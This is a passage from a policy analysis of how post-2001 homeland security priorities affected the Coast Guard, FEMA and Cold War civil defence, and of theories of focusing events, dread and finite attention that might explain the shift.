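| Programme | Hours before the attacks | Hours in fiscal 2003 | Change |
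|---|---|---|---|
| Ports, waterways and coastal security | 19,291 | 254,640 | +1,220% |
| Defence readiness | about 6,000 | almost 40,000 | +518% |
| Migrant interdiction | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% |
| Ice operations | 11,935 | 17,217 | +44% |
| Aids to navigation | – | – | −2% |
| Foreign fishing enforcement | about 8,000 | about 6,700 | −16% |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% |
| Domestic fisheries enforcement | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% |
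| Drug interdiction | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% |
| All programmes | about 534,000 | about 741,000 | +39% |

Port security gained about 235,000 hours, while all other work combined lost about 28,000. On balance, only about an eighth of the added port security hours came from other programmes. The rest came from growth, as the Coast Guard's budget rose by 32 per cent after inflation between 2001 and 2003, its staff grew by 9 per cent, and it bought many small boats.

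But the loss at sea may be larger than it appears from the totals. An hour in a small harbour boat counts the same as an hour in a large ship far offshore, even though a new harbour boat cannot replace a ship that used to chase smugglers in the Caribbean.

Some programmes lost hours partly for reasons other than terrorism. The Coast Guard sent 11 ships and 24 boats to the Persian Gulf for the war in Iraq. It also received fewer distress calls, and harsh weather early in fiscal 2003 kept fishermen in port. But officials acknowledged that the continuing emphasis on port security had made it hard for some programmes to recover. Fisheries patrols tended to shrink whenever the government raised the terrorism alert level, because the Coast Guard moved boats and aircraft to places at higher risk.

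The results of the shrinking programmes mostly held up. The Coast Guard saved 84.2 per cent of mariners in distress in 2001 and 87.7 per cent in 2003. The share of fishermen it found obeying the rules slipped only from 98.6 to 97.1 per cent. Officials credited better intelligence, technology and cooperation with other agencies, but GAO found they had little data to support this. Some of the measures are also poor. Recorded incursions by foreign fishing boats fell from 219 to 153, which counted as an improvement, but with fewer patrols the Coast Guard may have seen fewer of them.

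### The legal protection of ordinary missions

Congress had tried to protect the Coast Guard's work when it moved the service into DHS. Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, contains four main safeguards:

- The Coast Guard remains a distinct organisation, and its commandant reports directly to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
- Its authorities, functions and capabilities must remain intact "without significant reduction" unless Congress passes a later law.
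- DHS may not divert a Coast Guard mission, ship or aircraft to the "principal and continuing use" of another part of the department. It may make temporary assignments that do not reduce the Coast Guard's ability to do its own work.
- The Secretary may not substantially reduce the Coast Guard's missions or its capability to perform them. The Secretary can waive this rule for up to 90 days by certifying to Congress that there is a "clear, compelling, and immediate need".

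The act also required the department's inspector general to review the Coast Guard's performance every year, until Congress repealed that requirement in 2014.

The hours for 2003 are not a fair test of these clauses, because most of the largest decline, in drug interdiction, came before the act became law on 25 November 2002. Drug interdiction had already fallen to 78,002 hours in the fiscal year that ended that September, and that fall made up more than four-fifths of its total decline by 2003. The safeguards did not require the Coast Guard to restore hours it had already cut.

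The wording of the safeguards was a more lasting weakness, because it protects the Coast Guard only from the rest of DHS and lets port security draw resources from search and rescue. Section 888 originally listed six "non-homeland security missions", including search and rescue and fisheries enforcement, but none of the four safeguards gives them more protection than the Coast Guard's other missions. Guarding a harbour is also a Coast Guard mission, so the safeguards do not stop a commander from sending a fisheries patrol boat to do it.

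The act also classed drug interdiction as a homeland security mission, although GAO had previously counted it outside homeland security. This affects any measure of displacement that uses the act's categories. Drug interdiction lost about 53,000 hours, more than search and rescue and domestic fisheries enforcement lost combined, and the act's definitions subtract those hours from the homeland security total.

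Later figures show no return to the old balance. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) reported that total hours kept rising until fiscal 2005 and then dipped by less than 1 per cent in 2006. Maritime Professional's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009) reported that homeland security missions received more hours than the other missions in fiscal 2008, for the seventh year running, although the gap was narrowing. The gap widened again the next year, from 10 to 12 per cent, according to Defense Daily's trade news report *IG*. More recently, GAO found that a new focus on intercepting migrants since August 2022 had affected the Coast Guard's other missions.

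The clauses may still have prevented a different kind of loss. Section 888 would have made it much harder for Secretary Ridge to take work away from the Coast Guard, as he took preparedness grants away from FEMA. But the Coast Guard was also useful against terrorism and had a fast-growing budget, so DHS may never have wanted to break it up.

### Did FEMA's reputation protect it?

Roberts argued in 2004 that FEMA had resisted a counterterrorism mission because politicians and the public trusted it to handle natural disasters. He defined reputation as a belief that an agency can anticipate and meet the public's needs. In his account, FEMA earned its reputation in the 1990s through its links with professional emergency managers, its focus on a few achievable tasks, and Witt's skill at showing politicians that fast disaster relief would help them win re-election.

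Roberts drew a comparison with the early Cold War. In 1948 a government planner proposed a civil defence organisation that would also respond to natural disasters. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War, preparation for nuclear attack took over almost completely. Roberts thought the agencies of that time could not resist this shift because they had no reputation of their own. But the Defense Department ran much of civil defence in those decades, which could explain the emphasis on war just as well.

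Roberts interviewed 23 current or former senior FEMA employees and other emergency managers. All but one brought up the all-hazards approach without prompting when they discussed FEMA's mission. This is good evidence that emergency managers shared a doctrine, but it does not show that the doctrine gave FEMA power over the White House.

His best evidence for that is the fight over a new national response plan in 2003. The White House and Ridge told a policy team to replace the old terms and ideas. Ridge's chief of staff, Major General Bruce Lawlor, asked for a "battle book" with instructions for each type of disaster. One member of the team considered filling it with copies of the same page, to make the point that the response is the same for every hazard. The team's 53-page draft of May 2003 called for a "new paradigm" and made natural disasters only one of five types of emergency. State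 and local agencies objected strongly, and the team replaced the draft with an 11-page version that added terrorism to the existing all-hazards procedures. The White House's Homeland Security Council approved this version in September.

The episode shows that top leaders could order a new approach but could not easily make others adopt it. According to Roberts, state and local officials disliked the new terms, and replacing their existing plans and procedures would have taken time and money. They would have had the same reason to object if FEMA had been unpopular, so the episode is weaker evidence about FEMA's reputation.

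FEMA's success was also brief. Roberts presented his paper in September 2004, three months before DHS issued the National Response Plan and about a year before Hurricane Katrina ruined FEMA's reputation. He already noted that FEMA had lost Witt and its direct access to the president, and wrote that it would take several years to see whether the agency could withstand the shift of money and staff towards counterterrorism.

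A narrower version of his argument holds, because FEMA did keep natural disasters at the centre of its work. But reputation alone cannot explain why, since the FBI was also a famous agency with a long record against ordinary crime, and it changed far more. Perhaps a reputation protects an agency's old work only when politicians do not see it as the natural choice for the new work. If so, how much an agency changes depends on whether its skills suit the new threat.

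### Transferable staff and new capacity

FBI agents who investigated drug gangs could switch to terrorist cells almost at once, and Coast Guard crews could move from fishing grounds to harbours. FEMA's disaster specialists could not investigate plots or guard ports. They could have helped local responders prepare for attacks, but Congress gave that job to the Office for Domestic Preparedness. FEMA kept its mission partly because terrorism money and authority went elsewhere.

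New capacity probably explains why the FBI's ordinary work shrank so much more than the Coast Guard's; transferable skills do not. The FBI's field agent positions grew by only 4 per cent between 2000 and 2005, so agents who would otherwise have investigated crimes had to do most of the extra work on terrorism. The Coast Guard's total hours grew by 39 per cent in a shorter time.

Local health departments fit the same pattern. The smallpox campaign, which began without dedicated funding, seems to have disrupted their ordinary work more than the earlier bioterrorism grants did.

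This explanation is based on only a few agencies, and capacity depended partly on politics, since Congress decided which agencies would grow. New capacity also makes up for the work an agency gives up only if it suits that work. The Coast Guard gained more hours than any of its shrinking programmes lost, but its new harbour boats could do little to restore the drug patrols.

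## When have frequent hazards taken over money meant for catastrophe?

Frequent hazards have gained most when the federal government promoted preparation for a catastrophe but left local officials to run the programmes. American civil defence during the Cold War is the longest-running example. The terrorism grants after Hurricane Katrina are a weaker example, because preparation for terrorism lost most of its funding but preparation for floods and storms gained little.

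### The Hopley report and its offer to localities

In October 1948 Russell Hopley, director of the Office of Civil Defense Planning, sent the Secretary of Defense a plan for protecting civilians in a future war. *Civil Defense for National Security* (1948), known as the Hopley report, proposed a small national office to guide states and communities, which would do most of the work with trained volunteers. Hopley wrote that the same organisation could help in peacetime fires, floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, and that communities should use it in natural disasters even if war never came.

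This was partly a way to get local agencies to take part. Roberts explains in *Private Choices, Public Harms* that supporters of civil defence thought these agencies would prepare more for a nuclear attack if they could use the same plans and resources in the disasters they faced more often. For example, a fire chief who doubted that Soviet bombers would ever reach his town might still want a better radio for other emergencies.

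The government did not adopt Hopley's plan. The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, passed after the first Soviet atomic test, dealt with enemy attack. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for FEMA, notes that neither the act nor its 1958 amendment mentioned federal support for local preparation for peacetime disasters. Civil defence agencies decided they could help with such disasters anyway, as long as they were building a capability for nuclear attack.

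At first local officials had little federal money to redirect, because the 1950 act did not allow federal funds to be spent on their staff. Matching grants for staff and administrative costs began in fiscal 1961 and totaled $266.7 million by mid-1975, or about $18 million a year nationwide.

### Floods, fires and storms

In 1953 the federal government made its civil defence agency responsible for natural disaster programmes too, and most states did the same. Roberts (2014) reports in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that by 1955, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed civil defence programmes to deal with natural disasters and other emergencies.

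Local practice could depart far from federal aims, as it did in North Carolina. The governor set up a civil defence council in July 1950, modelled on national plans, with a mission broad enough to cover floods and hurricanes. The council held meetings and handed out shelter designs, but by March 1960 the state knew of only 25 private homes and two public buildings with fallout shelters. The state's newspapers seemed untroubled by the lack of shelters and valued civil defence for its ability to coordinate a response.

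Other places came to judge civil defence by how it handled natural disasters. After a fire destroyed hundreds of homes in the Bel-Air district of Los Angeles, the city's civil defence director said that his organisation had passed its "stiffest test". When Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in September 1965, civil defence officials ran shelters for tens of thousands of people. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of civil defence against nuclear attack, and the city's mayor both assumed that hurricanes were part of civil defence's job. Teller complained that a faster evacuation would have saved lives, and the mayor replied that the city's civil defence was the best there was.

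Civil defence could also lose support by taking on storms. Portland, Oregon, had trained thousands of volunteer firefighters and built an operations centre outside the city. Then the Columbus Day Storm of October 1962 killed 40 people, and state legislators and the city council asked where civil defence had been. In 1963 the council ended the programme and its eleven full-time jobs. The fire and police departments took over the operations centre and evacuation plans, so the city went on using much of its nuclear-war preparation for ordinary emergencies.

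Floods did not take over the federal civil defence budget. Federal officials coordinated help in 180 major disasters between January 1953 and June 1964, but Roberts judges that work small beside the preparations for nuclear war. Civil defence spending peaked at nearly $600 million (in 1977 dollars) in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. It then fell to about $100 million a year in the 1970s, mainly because presidents preferred to pay for weapons and the public had lost faith in shelters, not because local officials had turned the organisation towards frequent hazards.

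### The nuclear-only rule of 1975

By the early 1970s federal officials were openly promoting dual use. The Office of Civil Defense paid for Newitt and Singer's *Increasing Peacetime Utility of Civil Defense* (1971), and in July 1972 the Defense Department wrote dual use into the directive creating the office's successor, the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency. The new agency helped to pay for local emergency staff, warning systems and operations centres that could serve in an attack or a peacetime disaster. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, called better disaster response a bonus, reasoning that a government prepared for a nuclear attack could handle a hurricane, while one that ignored nuclear attack might not.

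President Gerald Ford's administration reversed this policy in November 1975. The Defense Department told the agency to pay only for nuclear preparedness, and Schlesinger's successor, Donald Rumsfeld, said that state and local governments should fund whatever they needed mainly for natural disasters. The budget request fell from about $87 million to $71 million for fiscal 1977, with cuts to matching funds for local staff and to rescue vehicles that towns used in peacetime.

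State and local civil defence directors called the new rule unacceptable. John Davis, who ran the agency, warned a House panel in February 1976 that many states and towns might stop preparing for nuclear war. They saw defence against foreign attack as a federal duty and did not want to spend their own money on it.

Several state representatives made the same threat directly to GAO auditors, saying they would leave a nuclear-only programme. The auditors described this in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Federal, State, and Local Emergency Preparedness* (1976), the record of hearings held that June. They also said that dual use had made civil defence easier to sell to states and communities, which could use the equipment and staff every day.

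Congress sided with the states. A law of 13 July 1976 (Public Law 94-361) recognised that civil defence organisations could give relief in other disasters "without adversely affecting the basic civil defense objectives". It also let states use civil defence funds for emergency assistance in those disasters. Including a later supplement, Congress gave the agency $86.5 million for fiscal 1977, $15.5 million more than the administration had requested.

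The law left dual use as a secondary purpose, and officials remained unsure how much of it was allowed. Bardyl Tirana, who became the agency's director under President Carter in April 1977, at first wanted to keep the money for nuclear planning, but he soon concluded that doing so would lose him the states' help. In May he signed an agreement in which the states accepted a share of the work of preparing for nuclear attack as part of preparing for all risks, and his agency promised to adapt its programmes to each state. Carter endorsed dual use in September 1978.

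GAO's *Civil Preparedness Activities* (1977) reported that state and local organisations existed for both kinds of emergency but concentrated on natural disasters. A longer GAO report that August, Staats's *Civil Defense* (1977), described a programme with modest budgets and considerable disagreement. According to Yoshpe, it found that local governments could direct federal money and property to natural disasters, their main concern. Neither finding includes a sum, so they don't show how much of the money went to frequent hazards.

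### The return to nuclear planning in the 1980s

In the early 1980s the federal government tried to turn civil defence back towards nuclear war. Congress amended the 1950 act in 1980 in order to revive the programme. FEMA, which had taken it over the year before, answered with a seven-year plan costing $4.2 billion, much of it for evacuating cities. President Reagan endorsed civil defence in a directive of February 1982. Later in the decade, under Julius Becton, FEMA ranked its earthquake, hurricane and flood programmes last among its priorities, according to Birkland and Waterman (2008), in *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*

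Funding fell short of the plan's $4.2 billion, which would have been $600 million a year if spread evenly. In 1984 GAO found federal funding too low to carry out the plan and could not tell how many state and local governments would choose to take part. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?*, a complaint from a conservative research group that favoured the programme, put the annual budget at $181 million. FEMA had asked for $285 million for the following year, but Reagan's budget office proposed $119 million.

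Members of Congress also suspected that the money was shifting to other uses. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Use of Civil Defense Funds* records that a House subcommittee asked GAO whether defence was still the main purpose of civil defence spending in fiscal 1984 and 1985. GAO's *Civil Defense* (1987) then found that FEMA did not adequately monitor whether state and local governments complied with the programme's requirements. Federal officials could change the programme's stated priority much more easily than they could check how county emergency managers spent their time.

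Birkland and Waterman argue that American emergency management has focused on national security since the 1950s, except during the Witt years. This fairly describes federal priorities in the early 1950s and again in the 1980s, but fits local practice poorly. Local officials had been using civil defence for storms for decades before Congress repealed the 1950 act in 1994 and Witt moved its remaining money to all-hazards work.

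### FEMA and the terrorism grants after Katrina

Congress responded to the failures in Katrina with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed on 4 October 2006. The act gave FEMA back the job of preparing for disasters as well as responding to them, and defined its mission to cover natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters. It required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management and made that person the president's principal adviser on the subject. It also required FEMA to build the kind of trained response teams it had let decline.

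When the changes took effect in 2007, FEMA also took over the main terrorism grants, which it had never had before, from the successor to the Office for Domestic Preparedness. This was close to the arrangement that Bush had proposed in 2002 and Congress had rejected. Other parts of DHS remained responsible for protecting infrastructure and computer networks.

Congress protected the new arrangement with clauses much like those it had written for the Coast Guard, and they have the same gap. They protect FEMA from the rest of DHS but do not prevent work on terrorism from displacing work on floods within FEMA.

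The grant rules changed less than the organisation did. A 2007 law confirmed the fiscal 2006 guidance, which had opened the main state grant to natural catastrophes, but the law kept the terrorism condition. The guidance also favoured disasters on Katrina's scale over the floods that a town might have every spring. The research organisation CNA (2026) describes a shift after 2005 towards regional planning for large natural disasters, then towards public health during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Much of the emphasis taken off terrorism therefore went to other catastrophes.

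The sums changed much more. The three main terrorism grants totalled $2,385 million in fiscal 2005. By fiscal 2012 the law enforcement grant no longer existed separately, and the state and urban grants totalled about $784 million. Over the same period, emergency planning grants rose from $180 million to about $340 million, while fire department grants fell from $715 million to about $675 million. These two all-hazards programmes grew from 27 per cent of the money in all these grants to 56 per cent.

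Most of that change was a cut in terrorism money rather than a takeover by all-hazards programmes. Terrorism grants fell by about $1.6 billion while all-hazards programmes gained about $120 million, so less than a tenth of the lost terrorism money could have moved to them. Congress was cutting spending generally by 2012, and some members complained that states had not yet spent earlier grants. The state and urban grants have recovered only slightly since then.

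Fusion centres are a clearer case of a frequent problem taking over terrorism money. DHS helped pay for these offices, where state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies. Roberts reports that most centres came to analyse many kinds of crime besides terrorism. State and local officials often praised them as a resource for policing, while federal officials doubted their value against terrorism.

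### What favoured the frequent hazards

Civil defence drifted further from its original purpose than the terrorism grants did, mainly because local officials had more discretion. A civil defence director in the 1950s worked for a governor or mayor, relied mainly on local money and volunteers, and had little federal supervision. Equipment bought with terrorism grants, by contrast, had to pass a federal test, and a fixed share of the money had to go to police work against terrorism. The fusion centres fit this explanation, because state and local agencies ran them and decided which cases to work on.

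Repeated use also favoured preparations for frequent hazards. At the 1976 hearings, Senator William Proxmire pointed out that emergency workers could perfect their skills in the natural disasters most common in their area. Floods gave them practice in warning, shelter and communications, and voters could see the results. Proxmire said that natural disasters did not exercise fallout shelters, plans to evacuate cities or equipment for measuring radiation. In 1972 the federal government stopped marking fallout shelters and stopped stocking them with anything except radiation monitoring kits. By 1976 many of the supplies from the early 1960s had reached the end of their shelf lives. The immediate cause of this decline was a shortage of money, but no flood or storm gave local officials a reason to replace the supplies.

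The United States never suffered a nuclear attack, and it had no second terrorist attack on the scale of the one in 2001. Spending to prepare for a catastrophe gets harder to defend the longer the catastrophe doesn't happen, while each year's storms renew the case for spending on frequent hazards. But civil defence spending peaked in 1961, after more than a decade without a nuclear attack, because the Berlin crisis had made one seem likely.

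### A takeover or a bargain?

Defenders of dual use would object that local officials took nothing from nuclear preparedness. In their view, the federal government secured local cooperation by letting towns use civil defence for floods, and there would have been less preparation for nuclear war otherwise. Roberts largely agrees. He counts the freedom of states and cities to pursue their own aims among the programme's successes, although he accepts that civil defence would not have worked against a nuclear attack.

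The objection depends on how many places would have left a nuclear-only programme. Suppose the federal government offers $100 million. If it insists on nuclear work and the towns that would have used half the money leave, nuclear preparedness gets $50 million. If it allows dual use and all the towns stay, but they spend 40 per cent on things useful only in floods, nuclear preparedness gets $60 million, so the bargain is worth making. If the towns that would have left accounted for only a fifth of the money, a nuclear-only programme would have given nuclear preparedness $80 million, which is $20 million more than under dual use.

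Testimony from 1976 suggests that many states would have left. The agency's director, the state and local associations and the auditors all reported the same reluctance. However, the states wanted to keep a subsidy, so they had good reason to threaten to leave. Congress changed the law before anyone could see how many would.

Local preparedness under the bargain was also uneven. In 1976 the agency rated localities from A to E. A C, the minimum acceptable rating, meant that a place had about half the capability it needed, and the typical locality fell between C and D on most important measures. GAO told the hearings that some small villages were well prepared while some cities had almost nothing. That was a poor result for a programme against nuclear attack, since large cities were among the most likely targets. Low federal spending could explain much of this, regardless of how towns used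 their share.

Dual use probably did keep local emergency organisations in the programme, as its defenders say, but the federal government had to pay separately for work that served only nuclear war. The best test of this is planning to evacuate cities before an attack, which was of little use in most floods. The federal government paid the states the full cost of that planning, more than $1 million a year in all. California still refused at first because its officials thought the idea unworkable, but by spring 1979 every state was taking part.

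## Can a threat's vividness and newness explain the shift?

The threat's vividness largely explains why terrorism rose so fast on the American agenda after September 2001, and its newness helps to explain why the government responded with new offices and plans. But vividness doesn't explain why some areas of policy changed much more than others, since the attacks were vivid in all of them. It also doesn't explain why the new arrangements outlasted the attention that produced them.

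### How an event reaches the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains his theory that statistics and reviews of existing programmes often fail to get a problem noticed until a crisis or a powerful symbol draws attention to it. Policy can then change if someone has a solution ready and the political mood favours it.

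In 1997 Birkland made the idea precise enough to measure. A potential focusing event, in his definition:

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals that harm could come later;
- affects, or could affect, a particular place or community;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

The September attacks fit this definition closely. *Effects of the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, by Rubin and Renda-Tanali, reports that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency was in a briefing on emergency management that morning when a caller told the officials to turn on the television. They ended the meeting and opened their emergency centre. The Coast Guard captain who directed the National Response Team learned of the attack from CNN. When officials and the public learn of an event at the same time, officials have little time to study the problem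 before the public expects them to act.

Birkland calls such events "potential" because many disasters have little effect on policy. School shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but rarely lead to new policy, partly because rival groups offer many competing explanations. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues list several factors that make an event more powerful. They include suddenness and severity, which are closely related to vividness, but also how people explain the event and which agencies and laws already cover the problem, which have little to do with it.

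Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, offer a reason why the response to such an event can be so large. Governments have plenty of information, they argue, but too little attention to use it all. The committees, agencies and interest groups that specialise in a subject also tend to filter out whatever does not fit their view of it, as farm policymakers once ignored the environmental harm from pesticides. Policy therefore changes little while evidence builds up, then changes sharply.

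American terrorism policy seems to fit the theory. According to the National Academies' *Terrorism* (2004), several national commissions examined the threat in the late 1990s, and some members of Congress complained that the country had no coherent strategy and that they could hardly tell how much it was spending. The big increase in grants came only after the attacks. But the theory is better at explaining why policy changes suddenly than at predicting which problem will prompt the next change, or in what direction. It would have been equally consistent with a surge of money for the FBI and nothing for fire departments.

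### Dread and neglected probabilities

Some dangers hold people's attention much better than others that kill more. Influenza, for example, was killing several times as many Americans every year as the attacks did. Paul Slovic and other psychologists found that, besides the number of deaths, people's sense of a risk depends heavily on how much they dread it and on how unfamiliar and hard to observe it is. Dread is greatest for dangers that people cannot control and did not choose.

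Terrorism rates high on both vividness and newness. Deliberate and ordinary food contamination could make a person equally ill, but IFT's *protecting the food supply*, an article for food scientists, uses these two qualities to compare them. It warns that even a minor attack could have a disproportionate impact, whereas consumers tend to underestimate the risk of ordinary food poisoning.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named a related tendency "probability neglect." When a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. William Burns likewise argued in Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) that memorable images of a terrorist attack lead people to overreact to very small probabilities.

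Suppose a city's chance of a nerve gas attack next year is either one in a thousand or one in a million. The expected number of deaths is a thousand times greater in the first case, but residents will picture the same scene in both. If they respond mainly to that picture, they will support roughly the same spending either way. They are less likely to make this mistake about floods, because most people who live by a river have some idea how often it floods.

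The White House left its planning scenarios unranked, which looks like probability neglect. Officials may have known that likelihood matters but lacked reliable estimates of it. The effect on spending could still be much the same.

These findings mostly concern ordinary people, but Congress decides the funding. They help explain the shift only if legislators felt the same dread or expected voters to punish them for ignoring it. Dread can also be reasonable. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can learn from a successful attack and try again, so there is some reason to react more strongly to a murder than to an accident that kills the same number of people.

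### Terrorism's effect on policy over 25 years

If vividness were the main explanation, a threat as vivid as terrorism should have changed policy in most of the areas it touched. May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) tested something close to this in *Widespread Policy Disruption*. They studied the threat of terrorism over 25 years in several areas of American policy on public risks, each with its own specialists in Congress, the agencies and interest groups. They examined how much attention policymakers paid to terrorism, how much policymaking followed, and how much federal agencies' involvement changed.

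Terrorism captured policymakers' attention in several areas, but that attention did not increase policymaking in all of them. Federal agencies' involvement also changed less than the creation of DHS would suggest. May and colleagues concluded that the specialists in each area had softened the disruption there.

Vividness alone does not easily explain this result. Everyone in Washington had seen the same pictures, so differences in vividness cannot explain why some areas changed more than others. The result agrees with the contrast between the FBI and FEMA.

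It does not show that displacement was small. The FBI took agents off ordinary crime by changing its own priorities, without a new law, and much of that change would not appear in a count of policymaking. Nor would a clinic that a health department cancelled to plan for smallpox.

In *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization*, May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) also looked for new interest groups in eight disrupted policy areas. Existing theories suggested that many would rush in after the attacks, because policy and responsibilities were uncertain. The researchers found limited evidence of such an influx. They suggest that policymakers wanted to reduce the uncertainty, so they called on the groups best equipped to help design and carry out solutions.

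The government built a homeland security arrangement that was weak but lasting. May and Jochim (2012), in *Policy Regime Perspectives*, describe earlier research with Sapotichne, based on congressional testimony, which found that many agency leaders and interest groups had not accepted "homeland security" as a shared goal. DHS had little success getting other agencies to work together, and state and local interests did not become strong supporters. May and Jochim call the arrangement "anemic" but note that hardly anyone questioned its existence, and they find its durability puzzling.

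Part of their answer is that contracts, grants and everyday government activity had become well established. A company with a contract for screening equipment has a reason to defend the programme whether or not voters are still thinking about terrorism. They also think the issue remained highly salient, so continued fear may have helped. But they note that many citizens saw the threat as receding, which makes fear alone a poor explanation.

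### Is attention a fixed sum?

People who complain that terrorism crowded out floods often assume that people have a fixed amount of concern, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry". A narrower idea, the "finite pool of attention", is that people think and talk less about other threats but may remain just as worried about them.

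Research after the 2008 recession suggested that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change. The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better test because, within weeks, it gave people an enormous new worry unrelated to any change in the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid-19. When the question was about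 the United Kingdom, almost equal shares chose each.

Attention changed much more. The researchers also searched almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. The highest monthly share during the pandemic was below the lowest of the year before.

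But climate lost far less attention than Covid gained. Tweets with the word "covid" made up 1.511 per cent of the total, while climate's share fell by 0.081 percentage points, so at most about a twentieth of the attention to Covid could have come from climate. Because these figures are shares of all tweets, climate's share could also fall if people tweeted more about other subjects. If people tweeted much more during lockdown, the number of climate tweets fell by less than half, though the pandemic still reduced climate's share of the conversation.

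The survey has two weaknesses. It asked whether people believed climate change was serious, which is not quite the same as asking whether they worried about it. Also, the 14 months between the two rounds included large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which might have raised concern while Covid lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between hearing about these events and a change in how severe people thought climate change was, so the second weakness probably doesn't invalidate the result.

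A larger project covered the United States, Italy and China. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early report on the project, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, gathered mostly between December 2019 and August 2020. When Covid cases and worries rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both increased. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to Covid, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. The published version, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), concluded that attention to threats may be finite but found limited evidence that worry is.

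Terrorism pushed other threats aside after 2001 but was pushed aside in 2020, even though people apparently still feared it.

Other research finds that worries do sometimes compete. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, used surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 and a model that ecologists apply to species that compete or eat one another. In its general form, the growth rate of environmental concern (E) depends on its own level and on the level of economic concern (M):

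growth rate of E = a + bE + cM

Economic concern lowers environmental concern if c is negative and raises it if c is positive. Economic concern has its own equation, so the effect in the other direction can differ. Sotis often found such a difference, in which more worry about the economy tended to reduce worry about the environment, while more worry about the environment tended to increase worry about the economy. A review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cites evidence that worry about the climate also falls during armed conflicts.

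Attention and worry may be more closely connected in the short run. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes research in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. This need not contradict the Covid surveys, because a passing thought can briefly sharpen a fear without changing a long-held opinion. The research does suggest that a threat nobody mentions will get less support when officials are deciding what to fund.

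This evidence suggests that people probably talked less about floods after September 2001 but did not necessarily fear them less. None of these studies covered officials, whose attention may be scarcer because a governor can attend only so many meetings. But an agency can hire more people, as the Coast Guard did, so even a strict limit on each person's attention does not fix the agency's total.

### Hurricanes, pandemics and terrorism

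Vividness and newness are easier to tell apart when only one of them is present. A great hurricane is vivid but familiar. Before 2020, specialists knew the danger of a severe pandemic well, but most people could not picture one. The attacks of 2001 were vivid and, for much of the government, new.

Katrina easily drew attention, but it did not last. In July 2007, after a quiet hurricane season, Tierney told Congress that concern might already be shifting back to terrorism. Birkland wrote in 2009 that the chance for major change had passed because economic trouble and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan dominated the agenda.

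Hurricane Katrina was much less vivid before it happened. Experts had predicted it, but FEMA could not get the money it wanted to plan for such events. The danger was equally well known before and after August 2005, so this is good evidence that vividness affects priorities separately from knowledge.

Officials usually learn of pandemics through slowly accumulating case counts, without any single alarming day. Bird flu drew worldwide attention this way in 2005, and planners could prepare for a pandemic before one came. Federal plans covered influenza well before Covid-19. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one area.

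One study compared outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 with mentions of the diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. Covid had a profound effect on both, but by early 2021, only a year into the pandemic and with most governments still busy with the emergency, it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. The line between slow outbreaks and sudden disasters is also blurred, since swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 spread fast enough to reach the agenda almost as a disaster would.

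Terrorism in 2001 was less new than it seemed. Beresford's *Homeland Security as an American Ideology* found that congressional documents called the country "the homeland" as early as 1995 and used "homeland security" extensively by 1998. Terrorism programmes had a substantial share of first responder grants before the attacks. Congress had also ordered a large federal exercise in 2000, and the Coast Guard captain who directed the National Response Team said it had created contacts that proved vital in the response to the attacks.

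For the public and most local agencies, however, terrorism was new. Rubin and Renda-Tanali write that matters once left to a small group of operational staff suddenly concerned people throughout the country. Novelty therefore depends on whose agenda we consider, since a threat that a few specialists have long known can be new to almost everyone who votes on funding.

Katrina and the September 11 attacks were both extremely vivid, but Congress created a new department after the attacks and reformed an existing agency after Katrina. Newness may explain the difference, but so may other factors. The attacks also killed about twice as many people, had an enemy behind them and led to a war, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

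### New experts and the "9-12 syndrome"

Newness could help explain the shift because people are already responsible for familiar hazards. Hurricanes have forecasters, emergency managers and professional associations, along with a long record of what has worked. Anyone with a different plan has to persuade or defeat these groups. A threat that is new to an agenda has fewer established experts, so new offices and advisers can take responsibility for it more easily.

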